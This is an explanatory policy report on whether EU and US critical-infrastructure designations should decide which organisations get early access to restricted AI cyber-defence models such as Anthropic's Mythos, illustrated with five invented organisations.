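# Using critical-infrastructure designations to decide who gets early access to AI cyber defence tools

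## Why access to AI cyber tools is limited, and what an infrastructure designation is

Some artificial intelligence (AI) models are better than all but the most skilled specialists at finding software flaws and writing code to exploit them. The companies that build these models, and sometimes governments, limit who may use them. A few organisations get early access, meaning they can use a model, or its less restricted cyber functions, before the general public can. One way to choose these organisations is to use governments' existing designations of critical infrastructure.

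A critical-infrastructure designation is a legal or official act, or a general rule, that classes an organisation as a provider of services whose failure would do a country serious harm. Governments in Europe, the United States and elsewhere designate hospitals, power companies, banks, water utilities and other such providers. Under the proposal, designated organisations would be the first to get AI tools for cyber defence. But legislators created these categories to regulate the organisations in them, not to decide whether those organisations should receive a tool that can also break into computers.

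### Why the same skill serves attack and defence

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an outsider make the program do something its owner does not want, such as crash, leak data or hand over control of the machine. Attackers and defenders search for vulnerabilities in much the same way. They read the code, or probe the running program if the code is secret, guess where it mishandles some input, and then build an input that triggers the flaw. Defenders need that last step as much as attackers do, because many suspected flaws turn out to be false alarms and triggering the flaw is the surest check. But the input that proves a flaw is real is also the beginning of an exploit, the code an intruder uses to get in. Their work differs only after this point, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker breaks in.

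Skills like this are dual-use, meaning useful for both defence and attack. The American AI developer Anthropic had acknowledged this in February 2026, when one of its models worked out its own methods for finding security flaws in open-source software after researchers had given it only the goal (Fortune, 2026). This makes it hard to police a model by the content of requests. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes safeguards on the company's public models that block most cyber work and still stop some legitimate coding. A filter strict enough to refuse an attacker's request for a working exploit will also refuse a hospital's security team that wants to know whether a reported flaw is real. The two requests may be identical, differing only in who is asking and whose system they mean to test. A developer can learn that only by vetting applicants, which means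 checking their identity, purpose, security and record before granting access.

The other argument for limiting access is that attackers can move faster than defenders. An attacker needs only one working exploit and one unpatched machine, while defenders must confirm the flaw, report it to whoever maintains the software, wait for a patch, test it and install it everywhere. Once the patch is published, attackers can study it to work out what was broken, then target machines that don't have it yet. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes a test on a publicly known flaw in the kernel, or core, of Microsoft's Windows operating system, for which an Anthropic model produced a working exploit in 31 minutes. A hospital that installs updates once a month would stay exposed to such an exploit for weeks.

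Limiting access is meant to give defenders a head start. If they get the model some months before attackers have anything as good, they can find and fix the worst vulnerabilities first. For this to work, the restricted group has to keep the model out of attackers' hands, and its members have to get patches installed for the vulnerabilities they find before rival models arrive. Each organisation that joins the group makes the second condition easier to meet by adding capacity for repair, but makes the first harder because it is another place from which an intruder or a dishonest employee could misuse the model.

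### Project Glasswing

Anthropic put the idea into practice on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model it decided not to release to the public. *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners, including Apple, Cisco, JPMorganChase, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also extended access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It committed up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

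The company justified the restriction by citing the thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had found, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it by connecting to it. Another, in the video software FFmpeg, was in a line of code that automated testing tools had run five million times without detecting it. In the Linux kernel, the model chained several flaws together so that an ordinary user could take complete control of a machine. The software's maintainers had patched the flaws in these three examples before the announcement. Willison (2026), a software developer outside the company, accepted the case for the restriction on the day of the launch in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security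 researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic always presented the head start as temporary. In June, its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) forecast that many other AI companies would have models of the same class within 6 to 12 months, and might release them without safeguards against misuse. In the same post, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications, which the April group had barely covered. By late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, had signed a letter warning of a narrow "defenders' window", as Otto (2026) reported in *100-plus companies call for 'global surge' in AI-powered cyber defense*. In October, Sabin (2026), in *Anthropic's plan to protect critical infrastructure*, already described hackers as gaining access to similar capabilities.

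The roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June. By October, the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws of all kinds, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). But Anthropic (2026) wrote on 8 October that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk sufficiently, and said the difficulty lay in the work after discovery. A verified flaw with no patch leaves the software's users as exposed as before. The June post had already described verification, disclosure and patching as the bottleneck, which suggests that access should depend partly on who is able to repair flaws.

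In December 2026 the public can use Anthropic's underlying model, but not all of its cyber abilities. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that the model is sold in two forms. Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Mythos 5.2 is available only by application. People who want access for security work apply through the Cyber Verification Program, whose three tiers loosen the safeguards by different amounts. Existing Glasswing members are moving into the highest tier, and the lowest is open to individuals as well as organisations, according to Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

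Some customers also benefit from Mythos without sending it requests themselves. Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's own code and suggests patches, now runs on Mythos 5.2, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) justifies this arrangement on the grounds that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user can steer the model directly, and that the danger is much lower when the user receives only a finished patch or a security alert. "Access" can therefore mean a scanning product, a model that will help confirm flaws, or a model that will write attacks, and anyone who proposes giving it to designated organisations has to specify which they mean.

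### What governments designate infrastructure for

Governments use designations mainly to impose security duties, decide where to direct help, and determine who must report incidents. NIS2, the European Union's general cybersecurity law of 2022, divides the organisations it covers into essential and important entities. Both must manage their cyber risks and warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident. In the United States, federal policy recognises sixteen critical infrastructure sectors and assigns each a federal agency as its main partner for advice and support. Incident reports also help protect other organisations, since an authority that hears from three water utilities in one morning can warn the rest.

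Designation rests on a judgement about how bad it would be if a service stopped, not on a finding that the organisation is well run. If anything, legislators impose security duties because they doubt that every operator would take enough care unprompted. A regulator who requires a hospital group to protect its staff accounts has not established that the accounts are safe. Designation also does not normally involve checking what the organisation would do with an offensive tool, which employees would hold the login, or whether anyone there could understand the output.

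It makes sense for a regulatory category to include many badly defended organisations, because they most need the duties it imposes. But using that category to grant early access is a serious problem, because an intruder already inside a weak network could use the model from there. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its own programme, where operating critical infrastructure does not by itself qualify an organisation for the highest tier.

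Still, a designation is some evidence that an organisation can be trusted. A designated organisation usually has a confirmed legal identity and a supervisor who can inspect or fine it, and over time it builds up a record of reported incidents. All three would help a developer that is vetting strangers over the internet, but the developer would still need to make other checks.

People often confuse sectors, legal classes, named registers and eligibility lists. A sector is an area of activity, such as healthcare or energy, and does not name particular organisations. A legal class is narrower. It consists of the organisations that meet conditions in a law, which may include a minimum size, and an organisation may have to work out for itself whether it meets them. A named register is an authority's record of particular organisations, and governments often keep such records confidential. An eligibility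 list is the set of organisations that may receive, or apply for, restricted access to an AI model. A private clinic might belong to the healthcare sector, be too small for the legal class and appear on no register, but still be on a developer's eligibility list because it applied and passed the checks. Equally, an organisation might be in the legal class and on a register but not on an eligibility list.

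### Five invented organisations

These five fictional cases illustrate the proposal's effects, and each tests a different part of it.

- A hospital group with 300 staff. Patients depend on it every day, and it buys nearly all of its software from other companies.
- A food producer with 60 staff. A week's stoppage would leave gaps on some supermarket shelves, and the firm has one person who looks after its computers.
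- A DNS provider with 12 staff. The domain name system (DNS) translates web addresses into the numerical addresses that computers use, so thousands of websites would become unreachable if this small company failed.
- A vendor of water-plant software with 20 staff. It runs no water plant itself, but utilities in several countries control their pumps and valves with its program.
- A cryptography library that volunteers maintain in their spare time. A library is code that other programmers build into their own products, and a great many products encrypt data with this one. The project has no employees and no registered company behind it.

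### The case for reuse, and what it leaves open

Speed is the most practical argument for starting from designations. Anthropic chose the members of Project Glasswing itself, and the project grew from about 50 organisations to about 200 in two months. In June, the company estimated that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced cyber tools, which is too many to pick by hand. Governments have already sorted large numbers of organisations by importance, so a developer could use their designations instead of repeating that work. This argument is weaker than it was in the spring, because Anthropic now aims to decide applications for its lowest tier within two days, without needing a government category.

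A related advantage is that the definition already exists. Anyone writing a new test of "critical" has to decide what counts as serious harm, how large an organisation must be, and how to treat borderline cases. Legislators have already debated these questions. Their answers may be poor for this purpose, but they are written down, so organisations can read them before applying.

The remaining arguments, which concern legitimacy, have held up better. Anthropic chose the June group on its own view that a successful attack on each member's code could be catastrophic; for most members, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The test is sensible, but the estimate was the company's own, and a rejected organisation would have had no obvious way to contest it. Three of the eleven outside launch partners, Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft, also offered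 the restricted model to participants through their cloud platforms. All three maintain software on which much of the world depends, so this is not evidence of favouritism, but it shows why a selection that rests on one company's judgement invites suspicion. Legislation creates public categories, officials apply them, and courts can often review the result. Reusing these categories would therefore leave less to a private company's discretion, although the developer would still choose which functions to open and whether to honour the category at all.

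Even a perfect category of important organisations would settle only part of an access decision. Whoever makes the decision has to answer three questions:

- Is the organisation important?
- Can the developer trust it?
- Can it use the tool?

Designations are most useful for judging how important an organisation is, though they work better for some organisations than others. A government listing the services that must not stop will readily think of a hospital group. It is less likely to think of a cryptography library, which provides no service to the public and matters only because other software contains it.

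To be trusted with these tools, an organisation needs both an honest purpose and adequate security, and it may have only one. Few people would suspect the hospital group of planning attacks, but its network might be easy to break into. The DNS provider could have excellent engineers and tight controls, but a developer would still want to know who the twelve people are to judge their intentions.

Advocates of a simple infrastructure list most easily overlook whether an organisation can use the tool. An organisation needs staff who can tell a real finding from a false one, and it needs either the power to change the faulty code or a supplier who will. The hospital group mostly lacks both. The water-software vendor has the code and can repair it once for all its customers. The volunteers can repair theirs too, unless they get more reports than they can handle. Johnson (2026), in *Anthropic rolls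 out program for ‘long-term commitment’ to secure critical infrastructure*, described Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source projects. The service grew out of requests from some projects for everything the model had found, including findings that nobody had reviewed. Its reports may contain errors that maintainers must catch themselves.

Anthropic has for now worked around the shortage of skills among operators of power grids and water systems. Its Critical Infrastructure Defense Program, which began in October, supplies models and engineers to eleven founding partners, including Dragos, Deloitte and Rockwell Automation, and those firms look for flaws in their customers' systems. Sabin pointed out that it is still unclear how they will test and install the fixes without interrupting power or water.

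## How European Union law decides which organisations are essential or important

NIS2 sorts organisations by what they do and how large they are, usually without an official's decision on each one. The rules are in Articles 2 and 3 and the two annexes of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), and for an organisation active in the EU they amount to four questions:

1. Does it carry out an activity listed in Annex I or Annex II?
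2. Is it at least medium-sized?
3. If it is smaller, does an exception bring it in anyway?
4. Is it essential or important?

Under a 2016 directive, each member state picked its own "operators of essential services", and their choices differed widely, so the EU adopted this uniform rule instead. The rule is easier to predict and quicker to apply, but it uses size as a proxy for importance, and some very small organisations matter a great deal.

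### Listed activities

Annex I covers eleven sectors "of high criticality": energy, transport, banking, financial market infrastructure, health, drinking water, waste water, digital infrastructure, information and communication technology (ICT) management for other businesses, public administration, and space. Annex II adds seven "other critical sectors": postal and courier services, waste management, chemicals, food, manufacturing, digital providers, and research.

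An organisation in one of these sectors must also be of a type listed in the annexes (European Union, 2022), and some of the entries are narrow. The only entry for drinking water covers suppliers and distributors of the water itself. Manufacturing covers only medical devices, electronics, electrical equipment, machinery, motor vehicles and other transport equipment, so a furniture factory is excluded whatever its size. The digital providers are online marketplaces, search engines and social networks. Neither annex has an entry for companies that write software.

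### The size threshold

NIS2 takes its size limits from the EU's standard definition of small and medium-sized enterprises, Commission Recommendation 2003/361/EC. The last row of the table comes from a 2025 recommendation and has no effect under NIS2 today, but the Commission wants to add it.

| Size of enterprise | Staff | Annual turnover | Balance-sheet total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Micro | Fewer than 10 | Up to €2 million | Up to €2 million |
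| Small | Fewer than 50 | Up to €10 million | Up to €10 million |
| Medium-sized | Fewer than 250 | Up to €50 million | Up to €43 million |
| Small mid-cap | Fewer than 750 | Up to €150 million | Up to €129 million |

To stay within a row, a company must be under the staff limit and within at least one of the two financial limits. It becomes medium-sized when it reaches 50 staff, or when its turnover and balance sheet both exceed €10 million. A firm with 20 staff, a turnover of €12 million and a balance sheet of €11 million is medium-sized. A trading firm with 49 staff, a turnover of €80 million and a balance sheet of €8 million is small. A company stops being medium-sized when it reaches 250 staff, or when its turnover exceeds €50 million and its balance sheet exceeds €43 million.

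An organisation's size generally includes its parent company's staff and money, so a 30-person clinic that belongs to a large hospital chain may count as large. Member states can disregard the parent if the clinic is independent of it, particularly in its computer systems and the services it provides. Under the Recommendation, a business normally cannot count as small if public bodies hold 25% or more of it, but that rule does not apply under Article 2 of NIS2. A town's waterworks with fifteen staff therefore still counts as small, and it is outside the directive unless an exception applies.

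### Exceptions to the threshold, and the two classes

The law firm Osborne Clarke's annotated copy of *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2025) gives the exceptions in Article 2. The directive automatically covers several kinds of business at any size: providers of public telecoms networks and services, DNS service providers, companies that register domain names for customers, registries that run top-level domains such as .fr, and trust service providers, which issue electronic signatures and website certificates. It also covers central government bodies, and regional ones whose services a risk assessment finds important enough.

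Other exceptions depend on a member state's judgement. A state can apply the law to a small organisation of a listed type if that organisation is the country's only provider of an essential service, or if its failure could seriously affect public safety, public security or public health. It can also do so if a failure could spread through a whole system, or if the organisation has particular national or regional importance. A state could include the fifteen-person waterworks on these grounds if the town had no other safe supply.

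Article 3 then separates essential from important entities. An Annex I organisation is normally essential if it exceeds the limits for a medium-sized organisation and important if it does not. An Annex II organisation is normally important, even if it is large. DNS service providers, top-level domain registries and central government bodies are essential at any size, and so are "qualified" trust service providers, which have met stricter EU requirements. Public telecoms providers are essential if they are medium-sized or larger. A member state can also class an organisation as essential on the same judgement-based grounds it uses to bring small organisations under the law.

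Both classes have the same basic security duties, but essential entities face higher fines and closer supervision. National law must set the maximum fine for breaching those duties at no less than €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for an essential entity, and €7 million or 1.4% for an important one. Authorities can carry out random checks on essential entities, but they act on an important entity only when they have evidence or some other indication that it is breaking the rules. This matters to an AI developer who hopes to treat designation as a sign of trustworthiness, because an important entity may have a clean record only because nobody has inspected it.

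### Three of the five organisations are inside

The hospital group is essential under Article 3(1)(a) because it provides healthcare, an Annex I activity, and its 300 staff exceed the limit of 250. This assumes that they all work full time, because the Recommendation counts a half-time employee as half a person. If 150 of them worked half time, the group would have the equivalent of 225 staff. If its finances were also within the medium-sized limits, it would then be important rather than essential, even though it had the same patients and computers.

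The food producer comes under Annex II, which lists food businesses engaged in wholesale distribution and industrial production and processing. That covers a firm that makes food in volume for supermarkets but not a baker who sells only over the counter. The producer has 60 staff, which puts it over the threshold in Article 2(1), and Article 3(2) classes it as important. It would keep that status if it lost its one computer specialist.

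The 12-person DNS provider is too small to be covered on size alone, but Article 2(2)(a) covers DNS providers of any size and Article 3(1)(b) makes them essential. It therefore faces closer supervision than a food producer five times its size. The definition of a DNS provider includes firms that answer DNS queries for the general public or, like this one, hold the official address records for other people's websites. It excludes a company that runs DNS only for its own offices.

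### Why a software supplier can be outside while its customers are inside

The 20-person vendor of water-plant software is excluded at the first question, because it neither supplies nor distributes water and neither annex lists software publishers. Many of its customers are covered, since a water supplier with 50 or more staff is at least an important entity and one with 250 is essential. The law applies to the organisations that provide the service to the public, and the vendor only supplies software to them.

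The exceptions in Article 2(2) do not cover the vendor, because they apply only to organisations of a type listed in the annexes. A government could not use them to designate the vendor, even if it was convinced that the vendor's failure would stop pumps in several countries. Article 5 does allow member states to adopt stricter cybersecurity rules, so a national law could go further than the directive.

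The vendor's position might change if it sold the same program, with the same flaws, in a different form. If it also maintained the program on its customers' systems, it could be a managed service provider, and if it hosted the program for them, it might be a cloud provider. Annex I lists both. At 20 staff it would probably still be too small, but a member state could then choose to include it. At 50 staff it would be covered automatically.

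NIS2 does affect the vendor indirectly, because it requires essential and important entities to secure their supply chains. Many do so by sending suppliers long questionnaires. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026) describes suppliers having to provide much the same information repeatedly in different formats. The vendor may therefore do a lot of NIS2 paperwork without being classed as an essential or important entity itself. A separate law, the Cyber Resilience Act, will require makers of software products sold in the EU to build them securely and deal with vulnerabilities in them. It becomes fully applicable at the end of 2027, according to the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026). However, it regulates products and does not class their makers as essential or important entities.

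This division is awkward for early access to AI tools, because a developer that accepted only NIS2 organisations would admit a water utility that cannot change the program but reject the firm able to change it.

The cryptography library is even further outside the scope of NIS2. The directive places duties on people and legally recognised bodies, and the project is neither. The volunteers could fix that by setting up a foundation, but maintaining a software library is not a listed activity. The nearest entry is for trust service providers, which are covered whatever their size. It therefore includes a five-person company that issues website certificates, but not the library the company uses to create them.

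### Critical entities, identified one by one

The EU has a second kind of designation that relies much more on judgement. The Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, adopted on the same day as NIS2, covers an organisation's ability to keep services running through floods, sabotage, terrorism and other disruptions, but leaves cybersecurity to NIS2. An organisation becomes a critical entity only when a member state identifies it as one, and passing a size limit is neither required nor enough.

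Osborne Clarke's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557* (2025) describes how states identify critical entities. Each state had to adopt a resilience strategy and assess the risks to its essential services by 17 January 2026, then identify its critical entities by 17 July 2026. To qualify, an organisation must belong to a category in the directive's annex, provide at least one essential service, operate in the state and have its critical infrastructure there. An incident must also be able to significantly disrupt the organisation's essential service or other essential services that depend on it.

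Deciding what counts as significant takes the most judgement. Authorities have to consider how many people use the service, which other sectors depend on it, and how severe and lasting the harm could be. They also look at the organisation's market share, the area an incident would affect, and whether anyone else could provide the service. A hospital group with 300 staff that runs the only hospitals on an island therefore has a much stronger case than a group of the same size in a capital city with several other hospitals nearby.

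Within a month of identifying a critical entity, the state must notify the organisation, and the authorities for the CER Directive must give its name to their NIS2 counterparts. The CER Directive's main resilience duties begin ten months after the organisation is notified, so one identified on the last permitted day and notified a month later must meet them from 17 June 2027. Article 3(1)(f) of NIS2 makes every critical entity essential, whatever its size, and does not provide for a ten-month delay.

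This link between the two directives corrects some results of the size rule. The fifteen-person waterworks would move from outside NIS2 to the essential class if the state identified it as critical. The food producer could move up from important to essential, though it would be hard to show that losing one 60-person firm would significantly disrupt a country's food supply. States can also identify critical entities in banking, financial market infrastructure and digital infrastructure. Most of the CER duties do not apply to these entities, but they still become essential under NIS2.

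The CER Directive does not help the software vendor or the library, because states can again identify only organisations in listed categories. For the others, it adds an official's finding about the particular organisation, which is better evidence of importance than a headcount. That finding may be out of date, because states need only review their lists every four years. An organisation that becomes critical in 2027 could wait until 2030 to be identified.

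### How many organisations are covered, and how national law changes the answer

Member states had to report the number of essential and important entities in each sector to the Commission by 17 April 2025, and must do so again every two years. Article 3 does not oblige the Commission to publish the totals, and the public figures are mostly estimates. When the European Parliament approved NIS2 in November 2022, its lead negotiator, Bart Groothuis, spoke of around 160,000 entities across the EU. When the German law passed in November 2025, Germany's Federal Office for Information Security put the national figure at about 29,500, compared with about 4,500 under the old rules. Germany has a little under a fifth of the EU's population, so the two estimates are roughly consistent.

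If the figure of 160,000 is roughly right, NIS2 covers about 800 times as many organisations as Project Glasswing had in June. An AI developer that approved them all as users would give up most of the control that restricted access is meant to provide.

The number also depends on national legislation. NIS2 is a directive, so each member state has to transpose it, or write its contents into national law. Most states missed the deadline of 17 October 2024, and in May 2025 the Commission sent formal warnings to nineteen of them for failing to report full transposition. Germany had only just finished when the Commission proposed its amendments in January 2026, according to heise online's *Cybersecurity*. Where a state is late, organisations that meet the European test may have no national status to show.

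Even states that have finished can reach different answers, because the directive gives them several choices. They may include local authorities and educational institutions, and they may treat the operators they identified under the 2016 directive as essential. They also decide which small organisations matter enough to include and when to disregard a parent company's size. A university might therefore be covered in one country while a similar one in another is not.

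Some differences come from how states drafted their national laws. The German law allows a company to disregard activities that are negligible within its overall business, which the directive does not expressly provide for. DIGITALEUROPE's *Fixing certification supply chains and critical entities* (2026), a position paper from a technology industry association, lists national rules on scope among the areas that still need harmonising. The association's members would save money if the rules were simpler, but the Commission also acknowledges that states have had trouble interpreting the scope.

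Annex I, for example, lists electricity producers without setting a minimum output. Read literally, it makes a 300-person furniture maker with solar panels on its roof an essential entity, although furniture is in neither annex. An AI developer could not infer from that status how important the company is to the power grid.

### The amendments proposed in January 2026

On 20 January 2026, the Commission proposed changing which organisations the law covers and which count as essential. The main change to the classes concerns small mid-caps, companies that are too large to be medium-sized but fall within the limits in the last row of the size table. An Annex I organisation would generally be essential only if it exceeded those limits. Small mid-caps in Annex I would generally become important instead, with lighter supervision and lower maximum fines.

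DNS providers would lose their special treatment. Those below the medium-sized threshold would leave the directive, and medium-sized ones would drop from essential to important. The Commission justifies this by its aim of cutting administrative costs for small and medium-sized companies by 35%, but that justification does not address how many websites a small provider may support. *Recommendations on the Proposal Amending Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2026), from the digital-security industry association Eurosmart, backs the small mid-cap change but would keep DNS providers in scope. A member state could still bring a small DNS provider back into scope by using the discretionary exceptions or by identifying the provider as a critical entity.

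Electricity producers would be covered only if they met the usual size threshold and had a total capacity of more than 1 megawatt, which would exclude the furniture maker. The Commission also wants to clarify the entries for healthcare, hydrogen and chemicals.

Elsewhere, the proposal would widen the directive's scope. Providers of European Digital Identity Wallets, which people will use to prove who they are online, would be essential at any size. So would providers of the equivalent wallets for businesses, and operators of infrastructure classed under another proposal as strategic for both civilian and military transport. The directive would also cover all operators of undersea data cables, including private ones that the current rules do not cover.

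The proposed changes would affect two of the five invented organisations:

| Organisation | What decides its status today | Status today | Status under the proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital group, 300 staff | Annex I activity and size, Article 3(1)(a) | Essential | Important, if within the small mid-cap limits |
| Food producer, 60 staff | Annex II activity and size, Articles 2(1) and 3(2) | Important | Important |
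| DNS provider, 12 staff | Exceptions in Articles 2(2)(a) and 3(1)(b) | Essential | Outside, unless the state brings it in |
| Water-software vendor, 20 staff | No entry in either annex | Outside | Outside |
| Cryptography library | No legal body and no entry in either annex | Outside | Outside |

Both changes would be made to reduce paperwork, not because of any new finding about what happens when these organisations fail. The Commission expects the reform to ease compliance for about 28,700 entities, including 6,200 micro or small enterprises, according to the network-equipment company Teldat. If an AI developer tied early access to the essential class, the hospital group and the DNS provider would both lose that access.

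Two of the other amendments could make the categories more useful for vetting applicants. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, would keep a registry of all essential and important entities, whereas its present registry covers only certain digital businesses. Organisations could also obtain a European certificate of their "cyber posture", meaning their overall security, and member states could require them to have one. The certificate would give a developer evidence of how well an organisation protects itself.

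In December 2026 all this is still a proposal, which needs the agreement of the European Parliament and of the Council, where the member states' governments meet. The Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2026) shows that in May national officials had not yet started going through the NIS2 amendments. They had concentrated on a companion regulation, the Cybersecurity Act 2. Ministers were still divided in June over that regulation's plan to identify high-risk technology suppliers, according to Agence Europe's *Mechanism for excluding high-risk suppliers from ICT supply chains remains controversial*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that the Council had agreed a position in October on changes to cyber incident reporting, but those changes are part of a different proposal and do not alter which organisations are essential or important.

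ISC2 (2026), a professional association for cybersecurity workers, expects negotiations on the Cybersecurity Act 2 to run into the second half of 2027. Member states would have twelve months after the NIS2 amendments enter into force to transpose them. If the two texts are adopted on the same timetable, the new classes are unlikely to apply before the second half of 2028. The Commission must review the directive's size limits and sectors by 17 October 2027, and may propose further changes then.

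## How the United States defines critical infrastructure without one public list

The United States has no equivalent of NIS2, so a company there cannot work out from its activity and headcount whether it counts as critical. Congress has written a broad definition, presidents have divided much of the economy into sectors, and federal agencies have drawn up shorter lists for particular purposes. An AI developer that accepted every organisation in those sectors would offer early access to millions, while one that accepted only those on the strictest lists would probably turn away all five invented organisations.

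### The definition in federal law

Congress put the main definition of critical infrastructure in the USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, and it is now at 42 U.S.C. 5195c(e). It covers "systems and assets, whether physical or virtual, so vital to the United States" that losing them would have a debilitating effect on at least one of security, the national economy, and public health or safety.

The definition applies to systems and assets, not to the organisations that own them. An electricity company might own one control centre whose loss would black out several states, and a hundred substations, each of whose loss would cut power to only a few streets. Only the control centre would clearly fit the definition. The definition also includes virtual assets, such as code, so the cryptography library might be critical infrastructure under American law even though no legal entity is responsible for it.

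Congress set no threshold of deaths, dollars or customers, which leaves much to the judgement of whoever applies the definition. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) gives examples of officials applying the definition, or close variants, case by case. Judges can give a longer sentence to a hacker who significantly disrupts critical infrastructure. In a declared grid emergency, the Secretary of Energy decides which parts of the power system count as critical. Each decision applies to one case and produces no list that others could use. An AI developer that copied the definition into its terms of access would have to make the same judgement about every applicant.

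### Sixteen sectors, set by presidents

Presidential Policy Directive 21 (PPD-21), which President Obama issued in February 2013, set out the sixteen sectors now in use, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Changes to Critical Infrastructure Requirements* (2025). President Biden replaced the directive on 30 April 2024 with National Security Memorandum 22 (NSM-22), which kept all sixteen.

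As far as the public record shows, NSM-22 is still in force in December 2026 and the sectors have not changed, but its future is uncertain. In March 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14239 gave the National Security Advisor 180 days to review NSM-22 and recommend whether to revise, rescind or replace it. A year later, the Congressional Research Service had found no replacement. The White House's *National Resilience Strategy* (2026), published in June, calls for simpler governance across the infrastructure sectors and for a National Risk Register, but it does not mention NSM-22 or list any new sectors. In September, the law firm Covington's *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (2026) still described forthcoming federal rules in terms of the sixteen sectors.

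The White House's *National Security Memorandum on Critical Infrastructure Security and Resilience* (2024), which is the text of NSM-22, assigns each sector to one or two federal agencies:

| Sector | Responsible agency |
|---|---|
| Chemical | Homeland Security |
| Commercial facilities | Homeland Security |
| Communications | Homeland Security |
| Critical manufacturing | Homeland Security |
| Dams | Homeland Security |
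| Defence industrial base | Defense |
| Emergency services | Homeland Security |
| Energy | Energy |
| Financial services | Treasury |
| Food and agriculture | Agriculture; Health and Human Services |
| Government services and facilities | Homeland Security; General Services Administration |
| Healthcare and public health | Health and Human Services |
| Information technology | Homeland Security |
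| Nuclear reactors, materials and waste | Homeland Security |
| Transportation systems | Homeland Security; Transportation |
| Water and wastewater systems | Environmental Protection Agency |

These bodies are officially called Sector Risk Management Agencies. Each assesses its sector's risks and writes a plan for them every two years, passes on threat intelligence, and arranges technical help for operators. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, coordinates the work across all sixteen sectors.

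A sector agency does not necessarily regulate its sector. Homeland Security is responsible for the nuclear sector, for instance, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission oversees safety and security at nuclear power plants. An AI developer looking for evidence that an applicant is supervised would often have to ask a different agency from the one in the table.

The sector agencies also may not know the companies in their sectors well. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2023 review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Officials told the GAO that they struggled to see their sectors' security problems because companies took part voluntarily and the agencies had little or no money set aside for this work. Companies' interest has also varied. In 2002, the food and agriculture sector set up a centre for sharing information about threats,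 but closed it in 2008 because too few members used it. Industry leaders did not revive it until 2023.

In March 2025, Homeland Security abolished the legal framework that had let companies and agencies discuss security in confidence. Geller (2026) reported in July, in *DHS proposes new critical infrastructure security framework*, that the department had proposed a replacement. An agency may know its sector's biggest operators well but have no information about a food producer with 60 staff.

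### Why belonging to a sector is not a designation

Companies generally decide for themselves whether they fit a sector's description, and the descriptions are very broad. Food and agriculture covers anyone who produces, processes, distributes or serves food, including farms and cafés. Commercial facilities include shops and hotels, and information technology includes software developers in general. Farms are only one part of one sector, but the United States has about 1.9 million of them, far more than any AI developer could vet.

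A company can belong to a sector without owning anything that meets the statutory definition. A café is in the food and agriculture sector, but its closure would not debilitate the country. Federal agencies use the sectors to identify which industries to work with, and the sectors were never meant to separate vital businesses from ordinary ones. In an issue brief, Auburn University (2025) argues that thirty years of widening use have made the term "critical infrastructure" less useful for setting priorities. That breadth does little harm when belonging to a sector brings only advice and an invitation to meetings, but it matters much more when membership brings something scarce.

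In March 2020, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, CISA published guidelines on critical infrastructure workers to help state and local governments decide whom to exempt from orders closing workplaces. Although the guidelines were advisory, some officials and business leaders cited them as authority for staying open. Labour groups and local authorities contested some of these claims, and state and local governments had to settle them. Some states also gave the guidelines legal force, which CISA had not intended, by writing them into their own rules. A developer that opened a restricted model to "the sixteen sectors" could expect similar claims, and would have to settle them itself.

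### Lists of the infrastructure that matters most

The federal government has tried several times to identify the infrastructure whose loss would do the most damage. An early attempt, the National Asset Database, grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006 after Homeland Security asked states and territories for nominations. The entries ranged from nuclear power plants to petting zoos and water parks. San Francisco entered its whole light rail system as one asset, while New York City entered subway stations separately. The department's inspector general found that the database included many assets of no obvious importance and might be missing important ones.

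In 2007, Congress asked for a much shorter classified list of assets whose loss would be catastrophic for the nation or a region. From 2009, Homeland Security judged nominated assets by four likely effects of losing them: deaths, economic loss, the length of any mass evacuation, and damage to national security. By May 2021, the list had 1,404 assets, 88 of them in the top level.

It was far more selective, but in 2022 the GAO reported that CISA and others it had interviewed still found the results of little use. Some states had stopped sending nominations because of the cost or because they lacked the expertise to model what would happen if a complex system failed. An AI developer would have the same difficulty if it tried to rank applicants by how much harm their failure would cause, and it would know less than a state government about local water and power systems.

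#### The "greatest risk" list

President Obama's Executive Order 13636, signed on the same day as PPD-21, applied a similar idea to cyberattacks. Section 9 requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to identify infrastructure where a cyber incident could reasonably be expected to cause catastrophic regional or national effects on public health or safety, economic security or national security. The Secretary must review the list every year, notify the owners confidentially, and let them ask for reconsideration. Section 9 excludes commercial information technology products and consumer services.

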